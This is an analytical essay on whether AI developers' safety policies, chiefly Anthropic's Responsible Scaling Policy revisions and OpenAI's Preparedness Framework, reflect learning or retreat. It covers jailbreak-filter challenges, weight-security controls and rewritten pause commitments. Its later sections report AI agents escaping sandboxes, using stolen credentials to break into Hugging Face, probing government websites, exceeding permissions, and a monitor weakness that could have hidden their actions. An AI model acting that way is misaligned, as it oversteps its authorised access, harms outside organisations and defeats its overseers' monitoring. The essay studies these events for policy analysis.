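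The main target was the "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question in a field. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge against an earlier version of the filters. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four did so on all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. The deployed filters could be weaker, because they are smaller and Anthropic tuned them to block fewer harmless requests.

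The same report concedes that "robust" can reasonably be read in more than one way. Anthropic took it to mean putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm. A stricter reading might have required blocking every route, or blocking the most likely ones completely. The company had good reasons for its reading, since no filter is perfect, but this time it chose the one that favoured itself.

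### Why so many teams had to cooperate

The filters were useless without work from people across the company. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems fast and cheap, and update them whenever the filters changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions had been blocked and decided who deserved an exemption. Anthropic also had to get the outside platforms that sell access to Claude to run the same filters. These teams had different managers, priorities and opinions about what was dangerous, so the executive responsible for the policy met them regularly to keep the work on track.

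The structural argument compares costs as if a company were a single decision-maker, so it leaves out the difficulty of getting several teams to do their parts. Suppose a safeguard depends on six teams, each with an independent 80% chance of doing its part. All six will do so only about 26% of the time, even if the company's leaders want the safeguard and can easily afford it. If each team's chance rises to 95%, the figure is about 74%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a company could miss many promises without being tempted to break any, and how small improvements in each team, gained through practice, could greatly improve the company's record.

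Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have made its models this hard to jailbreak without something like the policy. He still calls the result a partial success. It protects against a narrow set of misuses, and he isn't sure it was worth all the effort. Like Saunders on the other side, he is one insider with a stake in the matter, and nobody can check what Anthropic would have done without the policy.

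### Why the security work was a mixed result

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to model weights must now use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires. The company also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which works because the files are so large. A thief would need 100 days to copy a hypothetical two-terabyte model if only 20 gigabytes could leave each day. Anthropic had anticipated in its policy that 5–10% of employees would work on security, and it reported 5.2%, counting "security-adjacent" roles.

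Karnofsky welcomes the larger security effort but worries that the focus on model weights drew attention away from duller improvements that would protect against more kinds of attack. Anthropic staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that even skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met that lower requirement without the limits on outgoing data.

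Anthropic settled part of this disagreement by changing the standard's text. On 14 May 2025, about a week before the launch, it stopped requiring protection against all "sophisticated" insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new category includes anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic called the revision minor, but these are the employees best placed to steal a model, and the change came just before the company had to meet the standard. Anthropic met the standard as it stood at launch, but it is doubtful whether it met the version in force two weeks earlier.

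The launch also exposed a promise that Anthropic had dropped. In 2023 it had committed to defining the next level up, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that it had not fully done so. A spokesperson replied that an October 2024 revision had made the old text outdated. The company later added that its policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, although it lacked the detailed warning tests promised in the 2023 version. Even so, Lovely thought Anthropic seemed to be following through on most of its commitments.

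Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards support the growing-pains reading more on deployment than on security. In October 2024 the company planned four layers of deployment safeguards (access rules, real-time filters, after-the-fact monitoring and rapid repair), and all four were in place seven months later.

### From one framework to twelve

If companies learn from each other, good practice should spread, and it has, at least in the safety frameworks they publish. In September 2023 only Anthropic had one. By August 2024 METR counted three detailed frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The March 2025 edition of its survey lists twelve, including new ones from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

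Most of that growth came around the February 2025 deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul, and the count was still twelve in December 2025. This pattern makes it hard to tell how much companies were learning from Anthropic and how much they were responding to governments. It also suggests that a promise with a deadline can get results, at least when companies only have to produce a document. Some of the remaining signatories had taken small steps towards one. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

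The twelve frameworks differ considerably. All describe safeguards for deployment and eleven cover the security of model weights, but only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. A company that doesn't do this can conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. Cohere's framework is mostly about everyday harms such as discriminatory output and insecure code.

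Safety practices have spread among companies, as written policies have, though the evidence for this is thinner. Anthropic says that some other companies have built filters against biological weapons similar to its own. Several companies also share safety methods through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded after signing the White House commitments. Experts at one of the Forum's workshops helped Anthropic work out which biological threats ASL-3 should guard against. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford observed in MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) that competitors would not normally exchange this kind of knowledge. He also doubted that the commitments had caused the improvements companies reported, since the companies might have made those improvements anyway.

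Karnofsky's second goal depends on this spread. In his experience, officials care a great deal about whether a safety measure would slow the industry down, and the best proof that it won't is a company already using it. California, New York and the European Union have since required developers to publish frameworks. But Karnofsky concedes that no regulation so far has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

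### What would count as improvement

New safeguards and new frameworks show that companies are doing more. The growing-pains reading also says that they are getting better at keeping their promises, and to test that one needs a definition. An opportunity is an occasion on which a commitment fell due and a company could keep or miss it. For one developer, over one period and at one level of difficulty,

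miss rate = shortfalls / opportunities.

The developer has improved if this rate falls from one period to the next while the difficulty stays the same. An invented company shows why the last condition matters:

| Promises | Missed in year one | Missed in year two |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Hard | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| All | 4 of 10 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

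The company's overall miss rate has fallen by a quarter, but only because most of the promises it faced in year two were easy. It did worse on both easy and hard promises. Industry averages can mislead in a similar way. If inexperienced companies join, the average can get worse even while every existing company improves, so one has to follow the same developer over time.

Difficulty here has to mean what the promise requires, such as a given level of protection or length of delay. If it meant how hard the company finds the work, a promise would count as easier once the company learned to do the work efficiently, and the improvement would not show in the figures. Withdrawn promises also have to stay on the list, or a company could lower its miss rate by cancelling those it expected to miss. Changes in openness can distort the comparison too, because a company that starts looking for its own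 failures will find more of them.

Anthropic's review of its first year shows how far the public evidence is from meeting this definition. In October 2024 it disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of its policy, and judged that all of them posed minimal risk:

- It finished a round of tests three days late. The new policy extended the interval between rounds from three months to six.
- It replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which the old wording might have required. The new policy removed the ambiguity.
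- It left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model under test. It began to track such gaps systematically.
- In one area its tests were not designed to show that a model would stay below a threshold after a sixfold increase in scale. The new policy acknowledged that its methods could not yet predict this with confidence.

Few companies have been this frank, and the episode is good evidence that Anthropic was learning. But it doesn't show improvement in the sense defined above. Anthropic gave the number of misses without the number of requirements that had fallen due. Of the four fixes, only the third clearly made the company better at meeting the same obligation. The first made the obligation easier by doubling the time allowed, which Anthropic openly said was to avoid rushed and inferior tests. That may well have been good for safety, but it would reduce the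 number of misses even if the company got no faster.

### How long a practice can stay young

A sceptic might reply that the appeal to youth has no time limit. Anthropic's framework is now three years old, and a defender could make the same argument about it in ten years. Defenders can meet this objection only if they say in advance which shortfalls experience should fix, and by when.

One way to test the excuse of inexperience is to ask what knowledge the company lacked. Until 2023 no company had an example of a safety framework to work from. Twelve companies have now published one, so another company can't blame inexperience for not publishing its own. The same is true of model cards, which have been routine for even longer. But nobody has yet found a quick and reliable way to measure whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, so a company that misjudges this risk still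 has a reasonable excuse. One can also measure a company's experience in model releases instead of years, since each release gives it another chance to apply its rules.

The laboratory trial is harder to reconcile with the growing-pains reading. If every careful study ends after newer models have overtaken the one it examined, testing may never catch up, and the practice could stay immature however hard everyone works. The shortfalls would then be due to immaturity, as the growing-pains reading holds, but they would not pass. Companies also choose how fast to release new models, so they are responsible for part of the lag.

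### Whether the successes were merely affordable

The other objection is that these achievements were cheap enough for a profit-seeking company to accept. Anthropic says it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". In testing, the filters added only a moderate amount of computing, and Anthropic still put the model on sale. Under either reading, we would expect Anthropic to keep a promise at that cost.

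But the objection assumes that companies knew from the start how burdensome their promises would be. Anthropic significantly reduced the number of harmless requests its filters blocked between the research version and the deployed one, so the safeguard became less burdensome as the company worked on it. Experience can make it practical to keep promises that would once have been too burdensome.

It is less clear how far that process can go. The 2023 policy warned that higher levels might require research breakthroughs. People at Anthropic expected that ASL-4 and above would require protecting model weights from the best-equipped states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in the roughly two years the company might have, short of pausing development or something nearly as drastic. He says the urgency behind ASL-3 disappeared once the next goals seemed out of reach, and he concludes that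 a target motivates people only if it is both ambitious and achievable.

That is a sensible lesson about managing a company, but it limits the growing-pains reading. If frameworks work best when their goals are achievable, they will work least well where safety requires something a company can't achieve without falling behind its competitors. Karnofsky himself doesn't believe that such a policy will lead any frontier developer to slow down significantly on its own, and he thinks voluntary policies alone cannot keep the risks low.

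## Whether rewritten safety policies show learning or retreat

Under both readings, a company that has set itself an unachievable target will sooner or later rewrite it. The readings differ on which obligations will change, and when. A company that is learning would tighten some rules and loosen others, and could point to the experience behind each change. A company in retreat would keep the obligations that are easy to meet and drop the most demanding ones as their deadlines approach.

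Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best case to examine, because the company issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026 and logged the changes. The largest rewrite, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026.

### What Anthropic removed

Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic first had to look for a temporary measure that gave the same protection, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If it found none, it had to withdraw the model from use or, where the danger was theft, delete the weights. It also had to stop training any model of equal or greater ability until its security met the standard.

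In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay a model in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress.

- **Anthropic is well ahead.** It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
- **Its competitors are all careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

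Neither promise covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, which is when a pause would hurt a company most. A company far ahead can wait without losing its lead, and a company whose competitors have all built strong safeguards at least knows that they can be built. Anthropic has therefore retained its promise to pause mainly where C, the loss from honoring it, is likely to be low, as the structural reading predicts.

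Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused development to improve its safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also moved its most demanding security requirement out of its own commitments. Version 2.2 required protection against theft by states for any model that could dramatically speed up AI development. In version 3.0, a similar level of protection, the fourth of five defined by the research institute RAND, appears only among recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that the fifth level is "currently not possible" to show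 how hard such requirements can be. But the old policy's minimum was roughly the fourth level, although Anthropic had warned that it might need more. Karnofsky may be right that no company could reach the fourth level in time without nearly stopping work, but that would not make it impossible.

The change to the thresholds for automated research is harder to judge. Besides the junior-researcher threshold, the old policy had a higher one for models that could make two years of normal AI progress in one. Anthropic estimated that the effective computing power behind the best models, a measure that counts better methods as well as more hardware, had grown about 35-fold a year. Because yearly gains multiply, two years of progress in one meant a gain of 35 × 35, which the company rounded to 1,000-fold.

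Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy keeps only the higher threshold. Anthropic had promised that at the lower one it would have ASL-3 security and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. It dropped that promise two weeks after reporting that it was getting harder to show Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the lower threshold.

The rewrite probably spared Anthropic little work, although its timing looks like a retreat. The company had activated ASL-3 security nine months earlier and was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage. Karnofsky had also been pushing for a rewrite since February 2025, long before Opus 4.6 existed. But Anthropic now has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, rather than show that the risks are acceptable. This is a looser test, because a large enough benefit can justify a large risk.

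Some of the promises that disappeared would have been easy to keep. Version 3.0 drops Anthropic's promises to notify a US government body when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection and to rehearse for emergencies such as a pause in training. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks and, as Williams and Freund point out, gave no explanation. A company that wanted only to shed burdensome duties had little reason to make these changes.

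### What Anthropic kept and added

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain protections at least as strong, whatever its competitors do. This fits either reading, since a company that is learning would keep safeguards that have worked, but one in retreat would also keep those it had already paid for.

The largest addition is a series of Risk Reports, which Anthropic will publish every three to six months. They cover all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report must explain what the models can do, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that competitors create similar risks anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The report must then be approved by both its board and the Long-Term Benefit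 Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

Williams and Freund consider the coverage of internal models a real advance, because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. They say no other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable. The goals are not binding, but the company publicly grades its progress and says it will try not to weaken them merely because it cannot meet them. By April 2026 it had met two goals by launching a set of unconventional security projects and finishing an internal report on how its data-retention rules affected its safeguards.

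Anthropic set itself a harder goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of reward programmes it had run since April. This supports Karnofsky's view that achievable targets get results, although Anthropic both chose the target and judged whether it had met it.

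Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that an outside safety researcher could not properly assess its conclusions. The company's chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Trust decides whether the cuts go that far. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information.

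Karnofsky defends the high bar by arguing that almost nobody has experience of such reviews and that an unreasonable reviewer could do damage that Anthropic would struggle to counter without revealing secrets. The company was already running trial reviews and wanted to make them regular. But he says the requirement should ideally start earlier, and that it doesn't partly because time was short.

### How the escape clause grew

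The clause that lets Anthropic relax its safeguards because of a rival has changed with each major version of its safety policy. The first version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a catastrophe.

The second version of Anthropic's safety policy, published in October 2024, said the company might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that put the world at serious risk. The developer did not have to be a bad actor, and catastrophe did not have to be imminent. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered its requirements, it would admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

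Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to begin with strict requirements and could relax them if rivals were careless. Under version 3.0, it begins with looser requirements and will tighten them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. In April 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old clause let Anthropic follow a competitor across a threshold, while the new policy lets it cross first.

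Each change has made it easier for Anthropic to carry on. This could be called learning if the company learned that its competitors would not hold back. But anyone who defends the growing-pains reading on that basis has accepted most of the structural argument.

### The revisions after version 3.0

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. By version 3.4, it had added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the two it had listed, but it did not promise to pause in those cases.

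Version 3.2, from late April, contained a more substantial improvement. It allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and required the Trust's approval of the reviewers. A review can now happen before a model reaches the highest threshold, even if Anthropic's managers don't want one.

Other changes are harder to classify. In February the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that could significantly help an expert team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July it covered models that could replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists such a team would need to make weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold includes smaller disasters but requires more of the model, so a model might reach it before or after the old one. Anthropic had also added a second way to reach the research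 threshold. A set of models now meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost.

One revision clearly reduced openness. In February Anthropic promised to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who have regular security clearance. By July it had narrowed that promise to at least 200 employees, with lightly edited versions for the rest. Anthropic relies on employees to object if it has cut too much from a public report, but fewer of them can now compare that report with the complete version.

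The later revisions go in both directions, as learning would predict. None of them restored the pause commitment or the security requirement.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky presents version 3.0 mainly as correcting design faults. He thinks good binding rules are harder for companies to write years in advance than he once expected. If a rule turns out to be unreasonable, staff may follow its wording but ignore its purpose, or come to resent safety work in general.

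He also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would have done much good. The company could not have shown clearly that its models were dangerous, so he thinks outsiders would have considered it alarmist, which would have made it easier for its competitors to raise money and recruit. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but not a rule that would reliably identify them in advance.

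He preferred to change the policy early rather than late. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He argued that waiting until then would have taught others that they could scrap a safety policy as soon as it became inconvenient. This is a fair point in Anthropic's favour, but a company that expects its commitments to become burdensome in two years also has a reason to drop them now.

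Karnofsky denies that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player form of a collective action problem, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would do that too. Whether he is right depends on whether those companies would prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing. If they would, a law that bound them all would give them something they want. If a race is their best chance of catching up, Karnofsky is right, and they may also fight the law.

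He names no companies, so outsiders can't check his claim. His view also fits poorly with Anthropic's official explanation, which is based on a collective action problem. But under either explanation, one company's voluntary pause is unlikely to lead others to pause.

### The pressure to find models safe

Karnofsky also says that under Anthropic's old policy, if the company had announced that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, at great cost and, he thought, with little benefit to the public. So he felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

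Supporters of the structural reading can treat this as insider evidence. A company whose own findings could halt its business has a motive to avoid those findings, and Karnofsky saw that motive affect the developer with the strongest reputation for caution. Supporters of the growing-pains reading can answer that nobody knew how the rule would affect staff until Anthropic tried it, and that Anthropic then fixed it. Staff can report a worrying result more honestly if it no longer forces a pause.

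The pressure is more likely if the structural reading is right. Karnofsky's openness about the pressure fits growing pains somewhat better, but it is not strong evidence, because he disclosed the pressure while defending a change that freed Anthropic from the rule.

Anthropic's choice of remedy is more informative. It reduced the temptation by lowering the stakes, though it could instead have let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. People may judge this more honestly when crossing the threshold has few consequences, but such a threshold also gives the public less protection. Outside judges could have preserved both the honesty and the consequences. Few organisations have the necessary expertise and independence, but Anthropic could have promised to hand over the decision once a suitable body existed, with a pause still required if a model crossed the threshold.

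### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep the pause commitment. But he accuses it of breaking promises people had relied on, and says this will make it harder for AI companies to cooperate with one another and with governments. He now refuses to call anything in the policy a commitment and calls its contents intentions instead.

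Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so the charge depends largely on what its staff led people to expect. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger cited the sentence on pausing in the policy's first version and called the critic's doubts lazy. After the rewrite, he said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

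Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models against state-backed hackers. Habryka is a critic of the company and the conversations were mostly private, so his account would be weak evidence alone. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, largely confirms that employees gave this impression. He says much of the first version's text and many of his colleagues' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments seem far more ironclad than they were. He calls this poor judgement, on his own part as well as theirs.

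This, together with Karnofsky's admission that Anthropic was responsible for the misunderstanding, shows that the company's people promised more than it was willing to honour, but not that they set out to deceive anyone. Thomas says there was no secret internal policy with clearer rules, and that the early versions left important questions open.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher in AI governance, argued that Anthropic had benefited from the stronger impression. He said Anthropic and its staff had used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety and to promote voluntary rules when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment but disputed the last point, because he thought voluntary rules were meant to make similar laws more likely by showing that such rules worked. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the promise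 may have done harm even before Anthropic withdrew it, by weakening the case for a law that would have outlasted it, though nobody can tell what governments would have done without the promise.

Williams and Freund had reached a kinder judgement a few weeks before Mowshowitz wrote, after a first reaction that was "rather negative". They saw three courses open to Anthropic:

- It could keep the commitment and really pause, which would mean falling behind.
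- It could keep the commitment and then use the escape clause, which would reward it for arguing that it was adding little to the overall risk.
- It could drop the commitment, explain why and add other measures.

They preferred the last. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause anyway. But they also wanted it to promise more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing especially capable models. They noted that under the new reporting rules the company is still largely "grading its own homework".

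Their defence supports Anthropic's honesty more than it supports the growing-pains reading. They think openness is better than a promise the company would not have kept, and according to the structural reading, companies do not keep such promises. Even Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, although he wants people to hold the company accountable for having made the promise.

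The episode also gives a rough idea of V, the value of the reputation a company loses by revising a promise. Anthropic withdrew the best-known safety commitment in the industry, and many of the people who cared most about it were angry. Yet Mowshowitz himself expected the company to face no serious consequences.

### Similar clauses at other companies

OpenAI also made its safeguards depend on its rivals, adding a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, then announce the adjustment, satisfy itself that it was not meaningfully adding to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The clause is narrower than the one in the second version of Anthropic's policy because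 it applies only after a rival has released a system, while Anthropic could act when a rival was about to cross a threshold.

Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta published its first framework that same month and has had less time to revise it.

Three leading developers thus made their promises conditional on one another within about six months. They may have copied the idea, since companies can learn loopholes from each other as easily as good practice. But competition, not inexperience with testing, explains why all three wanted this exception.

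The same companies also added duties. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues recorded new sections on manipulation, misalignment and self-copying models, which widened the range of dangers that developers promised to watch for. How much these additions will demand of the companies depends on what they have to do when they find such a danger.

### The changes by cost and timing

The table sorts the main revisions by what each obligation would require of the company and how soon it was likely to come due. The cost ratings are rough because the developers have not published figures.

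| Revision | Direction | Cost of the obligation | When due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic broadens its escape clause (October 2024) | Weaker | High | No date in sight |
| OpenAI allows itself to adjust to rivals (April 2025) | Weaker | High | Depends on rivals |
| Anthropic narrows ASL-3 protection against insiders (May 2025) | Weaker | High | About a week later |
| Several developers add new risks (2025) | Stronger | Uncertain | Varies |
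| Anthropic drops its pause commitment (February 2026) | Weaker | Very high | Perhaps within two years |
| Anthropic stops requiring state-proof security (February 2026) | Weaker | Very high | Perhaps within two years |
| Anthropic drops the lower research threshold (February 2026) | Weaker | Low, unless its safety case failed | Perhaps within months |
| Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 safeguards (February 2026) | Unchanged | Moderate | Already in force |
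| Anthropic adds Risk Reports and a Roadmap (February 2026) | Stronger | Low to moderate | At once |
| Anthropic requires some outside reviews (February 2026) | Stronger | Moderate | Perhaps within two years |
| Anthropic lets its Trust request reviews (April 2026) | Stronger | Low to moderate | At once |
| Anthropic gives complete reports to fewer staff (July 2026) | Weaker | Low | Already in force |

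Anthropic weakened its two most burdensome obligations and added nothing clearly as burdensome, which is the pattern of a retreat. But the two cases are not independent. Security against state attackers was so burdensome partly because Anthropic would have had to pause until that security was ready. The two cases therefore count as little more than one piece of evidence, from one company.

The timing fits a retreat less neatly. Anthropic narrowed its protection against insiders just before it had to meet the standard, but it gave up its commitment to pause well before it expected to need it. It also took on several less demanding duties without being forced to by competition. A company could learn to run less demanding safeguards well and also learn which safeguards it was unwilling to accept while its rivals kept going. For promises as demanding as a pause, the revisions so far favour the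 structural reading.

Future revisions could favor one reading over the other. Karnofsky says a later version might tighten the commitments again if the old problems have mostly gone. If Anthropic restored a firm duty to delay when one of its models was close to triggering it, the company would be accepting a real disadvantage, which would be hard to explain under the structural reading. If it raised the research threshold or narrowed the conditions for outside review as its models approached that point, the change would be similarly hard to explain as growing pains, unless the company could show that the old rule had failed in practice.

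An opportunity to tell learning from retreat may already have arrived. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy shortly before its planned stock market listing. Any change to that part would now affect a duty the company has to carry out.

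Williams and Freund fear that other developers, in their next revisions, will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own promises without adding anything in return. A company that drops its conditions for halting development and publishes no equivalent of the Risk Reports will have copied only the part of version 3.0 that saves money.

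## Whether companies accept large costs for safety without being forced

Dropping a burdensome clause saves a company money, and adding a new kind of report costs it fairly little. Stopping the training of its best model or giving up a planned product costs far more. On the structural reading, a company does this only when something other than its own policy, such as a scandal or the threat of a lawsuit, has made it more expensive to continue. On the growing-pains reading, companies that are getting better at recognising danger should increasingly stop voluntarily, before the danger leads to public embarrassment.

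In February 2026, Holden Karnofsky doubted that a safety policy would lead any frontier developer to pause or slow down significantly on its own. His doubt can be tested as a forecast. A short pause would not prove him wrong, nor would a long one that a company made because its models had just broken into someone else's servers. By the end of July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted to break-ins of that kind.

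### The break-ins and the first pauses

OpenAI revealed in July that a swarm of its agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a testing ground. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, they used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for information they needed for their task. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, some as early as April, the Anadolu Agency reported.

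Reuters reported on August 7 that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. The company's written policy calls for safeguards during development at that threshold, so the policy probably did slow this work. The effect seems to have been modest, because OpenAI began releasing Astra less than four weeks later.

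On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. (Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the pause came after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it was running. The company also moved resources towards safety. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its later account, *Path to Astra*.

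Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its policy no longer contained a general promise to pause, so these steps were probably voluntary. But misconfigured security tests had caused the break-ins, and continuing to run such tests without checking them would have risked another.

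### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's second training pause is better evidence of restraint. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It could have fixed the error and continued, but it stopped training its most capable models.

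OpenAI resumed training its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after pausing, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began on 20 September, about five days before OpenAI made it public. OpenAI had also stopped running its frontier models inside the company, which presumably slowed its own researchers.

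The Associated Press instead linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. If OpenAI's dates are right, it paused before the September escape received any publicity. But the company was already under scrutiny for the earlier incidents, and Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in that month.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They used these to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI also found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much popular web software uses. The company says it fixed the weaknesses and blocked internet access before it resumed training. It also says it found no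 route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

These repairs make the pause look like more than a gesture, and a company that learns from its mistakes would make them. But OpenAI alone decided they were good enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched everything affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

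OpenAI did not disclose until 23 October that training had resumed, so anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause lasted 33 days. OpenAI may have been waiting for the makers of Brotli to release a corrected version. Still, a company gets credit for a pause for as long as people think it is continuing, so it has little reason to announce the end promptly.

### The model OpenAI did not release

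On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

Here OpenAI acted before the model had reached the public, and it gave up both time and sales. This is the decision that best fits the growing-pains reading. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act, since few businesses would pay for an agent that might stray outside its instructions and attack a stranger's server on their behalf. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra revenue an improved version would have brought in.

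### What the decisions cost

| Decision | Length | What came before it | Did a written policy require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts internal work on Astra (August) | Unknown | Hugging Face break-in | Probably |
| OpenAI pauses training for release (August) | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Hugging Face break-in and an escape from a sandbox | Unclear |
| Anthropic halts outside tests and riskier training (August) | Several weeks | Three break-ins | Probably not |
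| OpenAI stops frontier training and internal use (September) | 11 days | Another escape and a Senate inquiry | Unclear |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Open-ended | Poor results in internal tests | Possibly |

The last entry includes "possibly" because a model that exceeds its permissions might well fail the test in OpenAI's framework for deploying its more dangerous models.

Neither company has given a dollar figure for these decisions, but OpenAI's two training pauses came to about 25 days, or 7% of a year, and some of its other work continued during the first. That is not trivial in an industry that releases new models every few weeks, but it is far less than the pauses, possibly lasting years, that people imagined when they read Anthropic's old policy.

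In Gan's model of racing labs, a lab accepts a month's delay only if it reduces risk by 8.3 points. If that requirement scales roughly with time, a 25-day delay would have to reduce risk by almost seven points. It seems unlikely that OpenAI expected two short pauses to achieve so much. Either the pauses set OpenAI back much less than a complete halt would have, or the real race is less fierce than the modelled one, or OpenAI had other reasons to pause.

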